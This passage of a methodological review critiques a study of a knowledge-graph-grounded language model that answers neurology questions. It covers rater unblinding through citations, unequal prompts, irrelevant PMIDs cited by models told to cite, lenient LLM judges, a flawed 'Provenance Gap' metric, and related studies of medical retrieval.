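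The answers contained obvious clues to which system had written them. The knowledge-graph answers had 23.8 PMIDs per 1,000 words and the baseline answers had none. The citations also carried a GOLD, SILVER or BRONZE tag, which showed how well supported the fact was in the graph. GOLD marks a fact from a curated source such as a clinical guideline, and BRONZE marks one that a single model extracted from a single paper. A neurologist who sees GOLD beside a claim is therefore told how reliable it is before judging it. All three neurologists are co-authors of the paper, and one had refined 22 of the 36 clinical scenarios that both systems answered. None had access to the key showing which system wrote which answer, but they may have known that the project's own system was the one built to cite PMIDs.

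The baseline also received much less detailed instructions. Ahmed and colleagues write that the prompts are "identical except for the evidence context", but the prompts in their supplement differ in much more than that. Each baseline prompt is three sentences long. The one for treatment questions tells the model that it is a clinical neurology expert and asks for comprehensive, evidence-based recommendations covering first- and second-line options, mechanisms and expected outcomes.

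The knowledge-graph system's treatment prompt specifies a seven-part answer with the detail of a treatment protocol, including "dosing, monitoring, expected timelines, and escalation logic". The diagnosis prompt calls for something like a consultation note, including which tests to order and which red flags to watch for. The prompt for questions about disease progression calls for a table of milestones and advice on what the doctor should monitor at each stage.

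Much of this raises scores on the rating form. Doses and monitoring make an answer more actionable, red flags make it safer for a GP to follow, and a table of milestones improves temporal precision. The baseline model could have supplied much of it from memory if prompted to. The knowledge-graph prompts included an instruction to add the model's own clinical expertise where the evidence was thin. When a neurologist scored one of these answers higher for actionability, the difference may have been due to the evidence, the prompt, or both.

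The knowledge-graph answers averaged 1,246 words, about 50% more than the baseline answers' 827. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the structured evidence and the citations. But at about 30 PMIDs per answer and two words for each citation and its tag, the citations account for only about 60 of the 419 extra words. In the oral-cancer study, where both kinds of answer had the same system prompt, retrieval cut the length by almost half. The tasks were different, but the longer prompts probably produced many of the extra words.

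All of this favours the knowledge-graph system. Even so, its gains in safety and completeness were small or uncertain, and a fairer baseline might have reduced them further. The verifiability gain is less open to this objection, because better instructions would not have given the baseline any sources. Telling it to cite would not have fixed this either. When the team told three other models to cite, most of the PMIDs they gave belonged to real papers in unrelated fields.

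A model with no sources may also not be the right baseline. The team tested ordinary retrieval from overlapping sources too, but left it out of the clinicians' evaluation to save the clinicians time. The retrieved passages carried no PMIDs, so the model cited none. Ahmed and colleagues conclude from this that traceability requires graph structure. The oral-cancer results count against that conclusion, since those models read ordinary passages and often cited them correctly by location. Attaching a PMID to each passage would be a simple way to test the conclusion. A hospital choosing between two systems that both use sources would learn more from a comparison with ordinary retrieval than from one with a model working from memory.

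### Different scenarios in each arm

The two senior neurologists each read only one answer per scenario. One scored baseline answers to 18 scenarios and knowledge-graph answers to 18 others. The other scored six baseline answers and five knowledge-graph answers. The difference between the baseline and knowledge-graph averages therefore partly reflects differences between the scenarios.

In the first round of the oral-cancer study, Vollmer and colleagues found that which question was asked accounted for 70.9% of the variance in accuracy scores. Some questions were hard for every system, and others were easy for all of them.

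If the same were true in Göttingen and scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the average scores for two randomly chosen sets of 18 scenarios would typically differ by about a quarter of a point, even if the systems were equally good. Smaller sets would differ by more. A quarter of a point is far too little to explain the first neurologist's 1.65-point gain for verifiability, but it is about as large as the same neurologist's 0.24-point gain for completeness.

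If the team allocated the scenarios at random, the mismatch adds noise but not bias, and the confidence intervals already reflect that noise. The share may be lower for verifiability, since the baseline cites no PMIDs for any disease. So the mismatch makes the smaller gains harder to detect or trust, but it is not a reason to dismiss the main result.

The trainee read both answers to all 36 scenarios, which removes the problem. But anyone who reads two answers to each scenario, one with PMIDs and one without, will soon notice that there are two kinds. The team then analysed the two sets of scores as if they were unrelated, which lost the precision that pairing offers.

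### Does it matter if raters know?

One reply is that doctors may not care where advice comes from. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report of 18 October, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates, whichever source they thought it came from. If physicians can ignore whether a human or a machine is advising them, perhaps they can also ignore whether a machine had sources.

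This is better evidence than the psychologists' guesses, because randomisation makes it harder to argue that the quality of the advice shaped beliefs about its source. It covers what the physicians chose to do as well as the marks they gave. Other people may react differently. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered survey experiment, found that participants considered advice more credible and more worth following when it was attributed to a human nurse rather than to AI.

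Although the physicians' result is good evidence against a simple bias about AI authorship in that group, it is weak evidence about the effect of citations. The neurologists in Göttingen were comparing one AI-generated answer with another, so a prejudice for or against AI would have affected both alike, but a page full of PMIDs and GOLD tags could have changed their scores. A source label only identifies the author, whereas a citation gives, or appears to give, a reason to believe the claim, and a sensible doctor should give it some weight. Physicians who are indifferent to the label could therefore still rate a well-referenced answer as safer than it is.

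### A fairer comparison

A better test would vary the content of the answers and the appearance of citations separately. Each scenario would have four versions:

| | No citations shown | Citations shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain answer** | As the baseline wrote it | With sham citations added |
| **Grounded answer** | With its citations removed | As the system wrote it |

The sham citations would be real PMIDs for unrelated papers, in the same format and with the same tags as the genuine ones. Models already make this mistake when a prompt tells them to cite. If the sham citations raise the scores for actionability or safety, the raters are responding to appearance, because the clinical content hasn't changed. Comparing the two versions without citations shows whether the evidence improved the content. Verifiability has to be tested on the two versions with citations, and a rater who looks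 up the sources should give the sham version a low mark. The researchers would have to tell the raters in advance that some answers may contain errors, and should explain the deception afterwards.

Both systems should get the same prompt, including the requests for doses, monitoring and red flags, except that one also gets the evidence. The prompt should also set a word limit. Trimming the longer answers afterwards would be worse, because a cut might remove a warning. If the lengths still differ, the researchers can report the results with and without adjusting for length, as the oral-cancer team did.

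Every scenario should appear in all four versions, but no rater should see the same scenario twice. With 36 scenarios, eight neurologists could each read 36 answers, nine of each version, rotated so that two raters score every answer. One of the senior neurologists in Göttingen scored the same number of answers. With 144 different answers and eight raters, the study would meet Tam and colleagues' recommendations for clinical uses.

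After scoring each answer, the rater should guess whether the model had sources, say how sure they are, and explain what led them to that guess. Asking before they score would encourage them to look for clues. Researchers should publish the result even if it is as bad as 98.5%. The sham citations would also help, because they should lead many raters to guess wrong. Researchers could then compare the plain answers that raters mistook for grounded ones with those they recognised as plain. The oral-cancer study had too few wrong guesses to make this comparison.

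## Does a high verifiability score mean the sources support the claims?

One of the knowledge-graph answers in the neurology study contained the claim "Reaches nadir within 2–4 weeks", meaning that the patient's weakness is at its worst by then. This is correct for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that comes on quickly, but the PMID beside the claim leads to a review of CIDP, a related disease whose symptoms develop over eight weeks or more. A doctor who only checked that the PMID led to a paper on nerve disease would have missed the mismatch.

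To be usefully cited, a claim needs a citation to a source that exists, is on the right topic, and supports the claim. The neurologists' verifiability question covers only whether there is a citation and whether the source exists. They had one claim to look up per answer and seldom knew whether the paper supported it.

For *Prompt matters*, which covers chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, two reviewers recorded separately whether each cited source was real and whether it contained the information it was cited for. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, also ask whether the source is adequate for the reader's situation. For example, a trial in adults might fully support a claim but still be a poor guide to treating a child.

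Doctors may not check whether a source supports the claim. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, US and Dutch physicians said they checked references by judging how reliable the source was, and the references gave them a sense of security. Judging a source's reliability would not reveal the CIDP mistake. Peng and Feng suggest that citations may discourage checking when it takes a lot of effort, though they have not tested this.

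### Models with instructions to cite

Ahmed and colleagues collected the PMIDs from several models' answers to the 36 scenarios, and their software looked each one up in PubMed. The software counted a paper as relevant if its title or index terms contained keywords such as "dystrophin" or "Guillain-Barré".

When not instructed to cite sources, GPT-4.1 gave two PMIDs, both for papers in unrelated fields, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3 gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 89 references by author and year, such as "Wolfe et al., 2016". The team counts all 89 as unverifiable, partly because a PubMed search for that example returns more than 600 papers. This standard is strict, because many neurologists who saw that reference in an answer about myasthenia gravis would recognise it as a well-known trial of removing the thymus gland.

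The team then told three models to give a PMID for every claim. The last row shows the knowledge-graph system for comparison.

| Model | PMIDs | Relevant | Real paper, unrelated field | No such PMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |
| Knowledge-graph system | 203 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

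Few of the PMIDs were non-existent. PubMed has tens of millions of records, numbered roughly in sequence, so a wrong number usually belongs to some other paper. Checking only that each source exists would have passed 94% of Opus's citations, although only 15% were relevant. Ahmed and colleagues argue that citing an irrelevant paper is worse than citing nothing, because a doctor who looks up the number finds a real paper and may not notice that it is about something else.

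They also conclude that better prompts cannot solve the problem. That is probably right for a model without search, but none of these three could look anything up. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a similar test in neurocritical care, describes prompting without retrieval as a conservative baseline that doesn't reflect optimised use. The knowledge-graph system copies the numbers from its graph, so the table mostly compares recall with copying. A model that can search PubMed can also copy the numbers from its results.

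The keyword test is also lenient. One of the 203 "relevant" papers is about ocular myasthenia gravis, which weakens the eye muscles, but the system cited it for a claim about recovery from Guillain-Barré syndrome.

### How often the abstract supports the claim

To test whether the sources supported the claims, the team extracted 858 claim-PMID pairs from the knowledge-graph answers and sampled 200. The scenarios covered three pairs of related diseases: Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy, Guillain-Barré syndrome and CIDP, and myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome. The team balanced the sample across these pairs and the GOLD, SILVER and BRONZE tags, with at most five claims per paper. GPT-4.1 then compared each claim with the paper's abstract and classified 106 claims (53%) as supported, 92 (46%) as neither supported nor contradicted, and two (1%) as contradicted. One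 contradiction involved the CIDP review. In the other, the answer said that about 6% of myasthenia patients had a certain antibody, but the abstract gave 4.2%.

Ahmed and colleagues summarise this result as "99% claim-support agreement", which counts the 92 undecided pairs as successes. They also compare their 1% contradiction rate with rates of 18–50% for fabricated citations and unsupported claims in earlier work on LLMs, although contradiction is much rarer than lack of support. The closest equivalent to those earlier rates in their audit is the 47% of claims that the abstract did not directly support.

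The 47% is probably too high, however, because the judge saw only abstracts. The abstract of a treatment guideline may list topics such as diagnosis, drugs and heart monitoring, while the recommendations appear only in the main text. The judge had instructions to mark such cases as neither supported nor contradicted. The results by tag fit this explanation. The abstracts supported 67% of BRONZE claims, 36% of SILVER claims and none of the seven GOLD claims, even though GOLD facts have the best credentials. BRONZE facts come from single studies, whose abstracts often include specific figures. Five of the seven GOLD claims cited one guideline on Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

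A similar problem affects VeriFact, a system that checks hospital summaries against patients' records. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Authority* that VeriFact often marked clinicians' own statements as unsupported because the clinicians knew things that were not in the record.

The other two GOLD claims cited the paper on ocular myasthenia for Guillain-Barré syndrome. One of the senior neurologists had already noticed this while scoring, and had also noticed that an answer presented a study of missed CIDP diagnoses as a guideline. She had read only five knowledge-graph answers, so such mistakes may not be very rare. These two papers appear seven times in the sample, and the judge marked all seven as neither supported nor contradicted. The 46% therefore includes both claims that the full paper may support and citations that are wrong. Someone would have to read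 the relevant parts of the 92 papers to count each kind.

GPT-4.1 also wrote the answers, so it may have repeated its own misreadings when it judged them. LLMs can do this kind of checking fairly well when they have the source. Genovese and colleagues report that VeriFact matched the clinicians' verdict on up to 92.7% of sentences. But the clinicians' agreement with each other was 88.5% on short claims that an LLM had extracted from machine-written text, and 66.6% on whole sentences by human authors. The 53% figure is not an estimate for all 858 pairs, because the team balanced the sample by tag.

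### Is every claim traceable?

Only about 37% of the claims in the knowledge-graph answers carry a PMID, but Ahmed and colleagues report 100% verifiability for the system. They argue that the model wrote each answer from graph links that all have PMIDs, and that the system stores the list of links, so a clinician can trace even an uncited claim. But the clinician would have to search the list for a link that matches the claim, and the list may not contain one.

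The prompts also allowed the model to use its own expertise to cover features missing from the graph, marking these additions with the word "Clinically". It could also recommend treatments missing from the graph if it labelled them as well established. The model seems to have added features, since the graph contains about 60% of those the team expected to see but the answers covered 72%. The team explains that the model can supply features from memory. In two scenarios, the model relied on expert consensus and disclosed that the graph lacked evidence, and the team found no cited claims to audit.

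In another experiment, the team planted 15 false statements in the evidence, and the model still gave the correct information in 12 cases. This is good for patients, but those 12 correct claims contradicted the evidence, so they cannot have come from it. The 100% figure is accurate for the PMIDs, which all exist, but not for the claims.

The 37% is uncertain too. Some of the uncited claims combine facts that the answer has already cited, and a reader could trace those easily. The percentage also depends on how the software divides the text. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) split the same medical answers into claims by three methods and got averages of 28.6, 13.6 and 3.9 claims per answer. If a method turns one sentence with one PMID into four claims, the percentage depends heavily on whether the PMID counts for all four.

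The neurologists' scores were higher than either percentage would justify. On their form, 3 meant that about half the claims had a source, so the knowledge-graph system, at 37%, should have scored a little below 3, but its averages were between 3.69 and 4.00. An answer with no traceable claims should have scored 1, but the baseline averaged between 2.35 and 3.03. Perhaps the neurologists gave credit for statements they knew they could look up. They evidently weren't counting citations, so a verifiability score of 4 does not mean that most claims have a source. The difference between the two systems is more trustworthy than either score, because general leniency would have raised both.

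### The Provenance Gap

Ahmed and colleagues combine coverage and citation in one number, the Provenance Gap, where 0 is the best score:

Provenance Gap = max(FC − ETS × r, 0)

FC, or feature coverage, is the share of expected clinical features that software finds in the answer by matching keywords. ETS, the evidence traceability score, is the share of the answer's claims that carry a verifiable PMID. The coefficient r is meant to reflect how reliable the citations are, and the team set it at 0.97 for the knowledge-graph system, 0.80 for the plain baseline and 0.50 for ordinary retrieval. The "max" sets negative results to 0. The average gap was 0.37 for the knowledge-graph system and 0.74 for the baseline, so the team says the system halves the gap.

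The formula can give a worse score to an answer that covers more of the expected features and cites sources for more of its claims. In the scenario DMD_BMD_DDX_03, which asks for a diagnosis between Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy, the knowledge-graph answer covered 38% of the expected features and gave a PMID for 45% of its claims. Its gap was calculated as 0.38 − 0.45 × 0.97 = −0.06, which becomes 0, a perfect score. The baseline's answer covered 75% of the features with no citations, and its gap was 0.75. In a treatment scenario, MG_LEMS_TX_02, the knowledge-graph answer covered every expected feature and gave a PMID for 83% of its claims, but its gap was 0.20.

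An answer can improve its score by leaving features out, because the formula subtracts a share of claims from a share of expected features. Even an empty answer would get a perfect score of 0. For a system that never gives PMIDs, ETS is 0, so r makes no difference and the gap equals the coverage. Ordinary retrieval has a smaller gap than the plain baseline (0.69 against 0.74) only because its answers covered less.

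The 38% may be too low, since the team checked by hand and found that 70% of the features marked as missing were in the answers but worded differently. But correcting this would widen the gap. If the answer covered 75% of the features, its gap would be 0.31.

The result also depends on r, which the team sets at 0.97 because the PMIDs are real and quick to look up, not because of how often the papers support the claims. If r were instead the 53% from the abstract audit, the system's average gap would be about 0.52, and the reduction from the baseline would be 30% instead of half. Since abstracts probably understate support, a fair figure would lie somewhere in between.

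It would be clearer to report the share of expected features that an answer both covers and backs with a supporting source. By the software's count, the answer with the perfect score of 0 could get no more than 38% on this measure.

### LLM judges with and without an audit

The LLM judges gave the two systems nearly the same verifiability scores until the team gave them a report on the PMIDs, after which the scores differed by more than three points. Ahmed and colleagues call this the first demonstration that LLM judges cannot detect fabricated citations without such a report, but the judges never saw the answers in which most PMIDs were wrong. They scored answers from the knowledge-graph system, the plain baseline and ordinary retrieval, and the last two gave almost no PMIDs.

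The judges made a more basic error in the first round, when they gave the baseline an average of 4.34 despite instructions to give a 1 to any answer without citations. One judge, Claude 3 Haiku, gave the baseline an average of 5.00 on all three disease pairs. This is good evidence against using these models to score verifiability unaided, but the team chose small, cheap judges, and stronger models might do better.

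The second round is harder to interpret because Ahmed and colleagues also changed the prompt, although they write that "only the audit was new". They told the judges to treat the report as the truth, to give a low score (1–2) to an answer with no PMIDs, and to give a high score (4–5) if most of the PMIDs were real and relevant. The judges followed these instructions, with Claude 3 Haiku giving the baseline an average of exactly 2 and DeepSeek-V3 giving it exactly 1. Their much closer agreement in this round mainly shows that three models can follow the same rule. A fairer test would supply the report without telling the judges how to score the answers.

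The rule also affected ordinary retrieval, whose score fell from 4.58 to 1.43. That system had been prompted to name its sources in words, for example "per GeneReviews" (an online reference work on genetic diseases), which earns no credit when only PMIDs count. In a worked example of their own system, though, the team accepts "GeneReviews, GOLD" as a source. The report covered only whether a paper existed and was on the right topic, so a judge could give a 5 to an answer whose papers did not support its claims.

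The report also changed scores on other dimensions. The knowledge-graph system's average lead grew from 0.22 to 0.65 points in completeness and from 0.08 to 0.56 in actionability, even though the judges were reading the same answers and the report contained nothing about missing treatments or unclear next steps. This halo effect in LLMs makes a similar effect in clinicians more plausible but doesn't show that one exists.

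### Two correlations with the neurologists

Ahmed and colleagues report two correlations between the judges' and neurologists' verifiability scores, 0.73 and 0.25. These are Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Both use the judges' second-round scores, but they involve different neurologists and different answers.

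The 0.73 covers about 46 of the two senior neurologists' ratings, which must include 11 answers twice because both of them scored those. The 0.25 covers all 72 answers and uses the average of one senior neurologist's and the trainee's scores. That senior neurologist had read only half of the answers, so the other half have only the trainee's score. The trainee also penalised citations for common knowledge, which the judges had no instruction to do.

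Even the correlation of 0.73 is little evidence that the judges and neurologists agree on which of two cited answers has the better citations. After the audit, the judges gave low scores to the answers without PMIDs and high scores to most knowledge-graph answers. A correlation with scores like these mainly measures whether the neurologists preferred the knowledge-graph system, which the comparison of averages had already shown.

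The team suggests using LLM judges with an audit to screen answers for verifiability. But on the full set of 72 answers, the audit didn't improve the judges' agreement with the neurologists, as the correlation was 0.30 before the audit and 0.25 after. The software that looks up the PMIDs can already find the missing and irrelevant ones, so a judge that converts the software's report into a score adds little.

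### SourceCheckup and DeepRare

Two other projects did more than count citations. SourceCheckup (2025), an automated system by Wu and colleagues, tests whether the sources in an LLM's medical answer support its statements. Ahmed and colleagues cite its finding that 50–90% of responses were unsupported. Peng and Feng describe the result more carefully, saying that working links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model used retrieval. Kim and colleagues likewise found that models with retrieval cited irrelevant passages.

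The 50–90% figure is a share of whole responses, so it isn't directly comparable with the 53% of claims in the neurology study. The more claims an answer makes, the more likely it is to include an unsupported one. The knowledge-graph answers contained about 24 cited claims each. If each claim had a 97% chance of being supported, independently of the others, about half of the answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. A system can therefore have a high share of supported claims even when many of its answers are not fully supported.

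Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had physicians check the references instead, in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*. Their system, DeepRare, ranks the rare diseases a patient might have and cites sources for its reasoning. *Nature* published the work in February 2026. According to Global Genes, ten senior physicians reviewed the references in 180 cases and rated 95.4% of them reliable and directly relevant. Some of the rest were realistic links to pages that don't exist, and others were about the wrong disease because DeepRare had misdiagnosed the case.

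According to the Lifespan Research Institute, the physicians judged whether each reference was relevant to the diagnosis. This is stricter than matching keywords, because a person has to decide whether the source matters in that case, but less strict than checking whether the source supports a particular sentence. A paper on the right disease could pass even if the answer misquoted its figures.

Ahmed and colleagues contrast DeepRare's 95.4% with the 100% from their own PubMed check, which they call "a categorically different commitment". They are right that software can check every PMID, while physicians can review only a sample. But the PubMed check was an easier test. It passed a paper on ocular myasthenia that the system had cited for Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the physicians who reviewed DeepRare's references would probably have rejected that citation.

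## Do the gains extend to actionability, timing and completeness?

A doctor may be able to check every claim in an answer and still find that it omits a treatment or the age at which a symptom usually appears. Studies that report a gain often compare quite different things, so it is harder to establish whether sources also reduce such omissions.

The clearest evidence of what sources add comes from studies that run the same model with and without them. Other studies compare finished products built on different models, so a gain could come from the model, its search tool or its writing style. A few compare a model that has sources with clinicians, which cannot show what the sources added. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), for example, specialists rated answers to questions about glucose monitor readings. They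 scored answers from a model with retrieval 0.99 points higher than clinicians' answers for actionability, but the model's lead for empathy was larger, at 1.06 points. Looking up guidelines is unlikely to make answers more empathetic, so some of the model's lead probably came from how it writes.

### Actionability

In the neurology study, the two senior neurologists rated the grounded answers significantly higher for actionability than ungrounded answers from the same model, but the trainee did not. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) also tested the effect of retrieval, on written feedback about psychotherapy. Clinicians compared 30 pairs and had no significant preference, though they leaned slightly towards the version without retrieval on actionability (p = 0.074). They agreed little more than by chance (kappa 0.15), so the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Useful feedback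 on a therapy session may also depend mostly on what happened in the session, which published sources don't contain.

Low, Jackson and colleagues (2024) found a much larger difference in an older comparison of products, *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems*. They put 50 clinical questions to five systems and asked nine physicians whether each answer was good enough to justify or change their practice. An answer counted as actionable if at least five said yes. The three plain models (ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave actionable answers to 2–4% of the questions. The figure was 30% for OpenEvidence, which retrieves and summarises medical literature, and 44% for ChatRWD, which turns the question into a study design and runs a new study on the health records of 63 million patients.

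The physicians knew which system had written each answer, because the formats were easy to recognise. Several authors worked for Atropos Health, which makes ChatRWD. The team chose only questions that could be answered by comparing two groups of patients, and left out questions about dose or duration. This selection suited ChatRWD.

The plain models also had no search tool, yet their prompt told them to cite any studies they referred to. When the team looked for the cited papers, more than 40% of Claude's and Gemini's and about a quarter of ChatGPT's could not be found. The prompt also invited the models to say when they did not know, and they answered only 58–78% of the questions. The 2–4% therefore partly reflects how badly these models cited from memory.

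The physicians may not have applied the question as strictly as intended either. Low and colleagues describe actionability as a stricter test than being relevant and evidence-based, but the panel found 15 of OpenEvidence's answers actionable and only 12 relevant and evidence-based. Physicians were apparently sometimes willing to act on an answer despite acknowledging its weaknesses.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the 2024 gap should not be expected to hold for current systems. In recent comparisons, general-purpose models can search the web, so a doctor choosing between products in 2026 is usually choosing between two systems that both use sources. OpenEvidence has also released new models. According to Healthtech Analytics' *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the new default, Osler, answers in under five seconds. Sackett takes about 30 seconds because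 it searches more times, and Snow takes about five minutes to produce a report on a complex case.

### Why 577 times made little difference

In the neurology study, counts and ratings differed most on timing. Using software, Ahmed and colleagues found 577 time-anchored claims in the knowledge-graph answers and none in the baseline's. Yet the neurologists gave the baseline between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5 for temporal precision, and none scored the knowledge-graph system significantly higher.

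Both results can be true because the software searched for times written in particular ways, namely for age ranges and for durations in ISO 8601, a computer format in which "P3Y" means three years. The knowledge graph stores its milestones in that format. If a baseline answer said that weakness usually peaks within four weeks, a neurologist would give it credit, but the software might not count it. Ahmed and colleagues also describe the 577 claims as anchored to PMIDs. If the software required a PMID, the baseline would have scored zero or close to it, whatever times it gave.

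The baseline's score of 3.7 suggests that it gave at least some times, since an answer without any should get a 1 under the rating form. The neurologists were lenient on verifiability and may have been lenient here too, but raising a 1 to a 3.7 would take a lot of leniency.

The extra times could also help less than their count suggests. Answers averaged 16 each, but 419 of the 577 came from the 12 scenarios about how a disease progresses or how two diseases differ over time. The nine treatment scenarios averaged only about three each. Since the neurologists' averages covered every type of scenario, much better timelines in a third of them could raise the average only a limited amount. More times may also add little once an answer includes the few that affect a decision.

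The team's own example shows a smaller difference than the count suggests. In it, a paediatrician learns that a four-year-old boy has Duchenne muscular dystrophy and wants to know what will happen and when. The baseline answer lists early signs without ages. The knowledge-graph answer lists six milestones but gives numerical ages for only two: difficulty getting up from the floor at 3–5 years and loss of independent walking at around 11. The others have looser timings, such as "through adolescence", or none. Ahmed and colleagues say the paediatrician could then plan heart screening at 10 and breathing tests from 12, but neither age appears in the timeline they quote.

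Even so, the two ages are probably more useful to a paediatrician than to neurologists, who already know them. A real gain is also possible, since each of the three neurologists gave the knowledge-graph system a higher average score, by 0.17 to 0.57 points.

Giving a model more text on a disease doesn't guarantee better information about timing in its answers. In the first round of LLM judging, ordinary retrieval scored lower for timing than both the knowledge-graph system and the plain baseline, although it drew on much the same sources as the graph. The retrieved passages probably contained many of the times, but the model still had to extract them and include them in its answer.

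### Following the evidence into the answer

The best evidence on how retrieval affects completeness comes from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025, since revised). The study tested GPT-4o and a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieval on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam.

Each question had a list of must-have statements, the individual facts an adequate answer needs, with 1,924 statements in total. Physicians had already marked these statements for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o selected them from expert explanations, and a medical student who checked a sample agreed with 81% of the selections.

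Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgements. Nine medical students checked whether each retrieved passage contained a must-have statement, and which passages the models had cited. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether the statements in the answers were true and whether the answers covered the must-have statements. They did not know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval. The models had instructions to cite sources both with and without retrieval, and the team removed the reference lists before the experts saw the answers, so citations revealed much less than they did in Göttingen.

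The search was poor. Software compared each question with a library that included PubMed, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia, and gave the model the 16 closest passages. Only 21.8% of those passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the passages were relevant. Together the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the software retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

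The models then selected poorly from the retrieved passages. Fewer than half of those they cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited only about half of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama cited 27%.

With retrieval, the share of answers that contained no false statement fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and barely changed for Llama (39.5% to 38.5%). This measure is strict, because a long answer fails if it contains one error. The share of GPT-4o's individual statements that were true fell by only 1.6 percentage points. GPT-4o's six-point fall amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and the experts' agreement on what was factual was only moderate (alpha 0.51), so the fall is fairly weak evidence that retrieval did harm. It is better evidence that this kind of retrieval brought no large benefit.

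Completeness fell slightly too. With retrieval, coverage of the must-have statements fell by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5.3 for Llama. The losses were concentrated among statements that no retrieved passage supported. Llama's coverage of these fell from 46.7% to 39.4%, so it was leaving out facts it had supplied from memory when it had no passages. When the model had a supporting passage and cited it, coverage rose by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 5.2 for Llama.

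This suggests that models use the passages to select what to include in the answer, which helps if the passages are good. But the team sorted the statements by what the model cited, and a model is more likely to cite a passage about a fact that is already going into its answer. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the sorting. The fall for statements that no passage supported is harder to explain by sorting, because the search results did not depend on the answer.

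### Repairing the search

The team then made two changes to the pipeline. First, the model answers from memory before any search, and the software searches with the reasoning from that answer instead of the original question. This helps because a passage about the right diagnosis may share few words with a description of the symptoms. Second, a separate program, trained on the experts' relevance judgements, discards retrieved passages that look irrelevant.

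Kim and colleagues tested this in multiple-choice format, using five question sets and 1,278 published cases from the JAMA journals. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Exam questions, ordinary retrieval | Exam questions, improved pipeline | JAMA cases, ordinary retrieval | JAMA cases, improved pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
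| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The improved pipeline beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested, but for the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, it did no better than answering without retrieval. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what textbooks and published cases contain, so the retrieved passages add little and irrelevant ones can still mislead.

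The clinicians' judgements of the improved pipeline are less conclusive than these exam scores. On 45 of the JAMA cases, experts found that Llama's answers covered 45.4% of the must-have statements with the improved pipeline, 44.2% with ordinary retrieval and 42.8% without retrieval. Those differences are too small to mean much in 45 cases. In 40 real dermatology cases, Llama's top three suggestions included at least one appropriate diagnosis 85% of the time with the improved pipeline, against 72.5% without retrieval. This difference looks more promising, but the comparison was exploratory, and all three versions missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases.

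Other teams have found clearer gains in completeness when the search was narrower. In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026), two blinded clinicians rated answers without retrieval at 4.21 overall on average, and answers from a system built on clinical guidelines at 4.68. Accuracy and completeness both improved significantly. Two raters is a very small panel, but in an automated check the system also left out less of the required knowledge (5.3% against 16.3%).

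The neurology study found no such improvement. The software counted no more of the expected clinical features in either grounded system's answers than in the plain baseline's, and the neurologists' completeness scores did not differ significantly.

### A more complete answer that psychiatrists liked less

Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, compared ChatGPT with their own system, MIND, which answers questions about the antidepressant escitalopram using patient leaflets and similar material from seven organisations. Ten psychiatrists, who did not know which system had written each answer, rated MIND's answers complete 70.3% of the time and ChatGPT's 56.3%. They rated the two almost equally safe (83.9% for MIND and 83.4% for ChatGPT).

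But they rated ChatGPT's answers accurate more often than MIND's (78.9% against 71.6%) and preferred them overall in 57.6% of choices. Hish and colleagues suggest a trade-off: longer answers cover more but give readers more to disagree with. MIND's answers averaged 84 words and ChatGPT's 45. Both had a 100-word limit, so ChatGPT could have written more, and length may explain part of MIND's lead on completeness. The two systems also used different underlying models, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the leaflets.

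MIND declined to answer 12 of the 50 questions because its material did not cover them, so the team compared only the other 38. Counting those 12 as incomplete, because the patient would get no answer, would lower MIND's 70.3% to about 53%. Declining may still be the right thing to do, and the team argues that questions about drug interactions, which MIND often could not answer, should go to a clinician anyway.

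The psychiatrists' ratings also differed from the automated ones. When software scored the answers against a rubric, MIND came first on all six qualities, including accuracy.

### Two blinded studies with opposite winners

The best-known recent comparison is the *Nature Medicine* study by Vishwanath and colleagues, who added a blinded panel during peer review. According to the *Peer Review File*, they took 100 queries that clinicians had typed into a private version of GPT at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Three physicians from a panel of twelve scored each answer from 1 to 4 for clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity for clinicians. The form had no question about sources or whether the reader could act on the answer.

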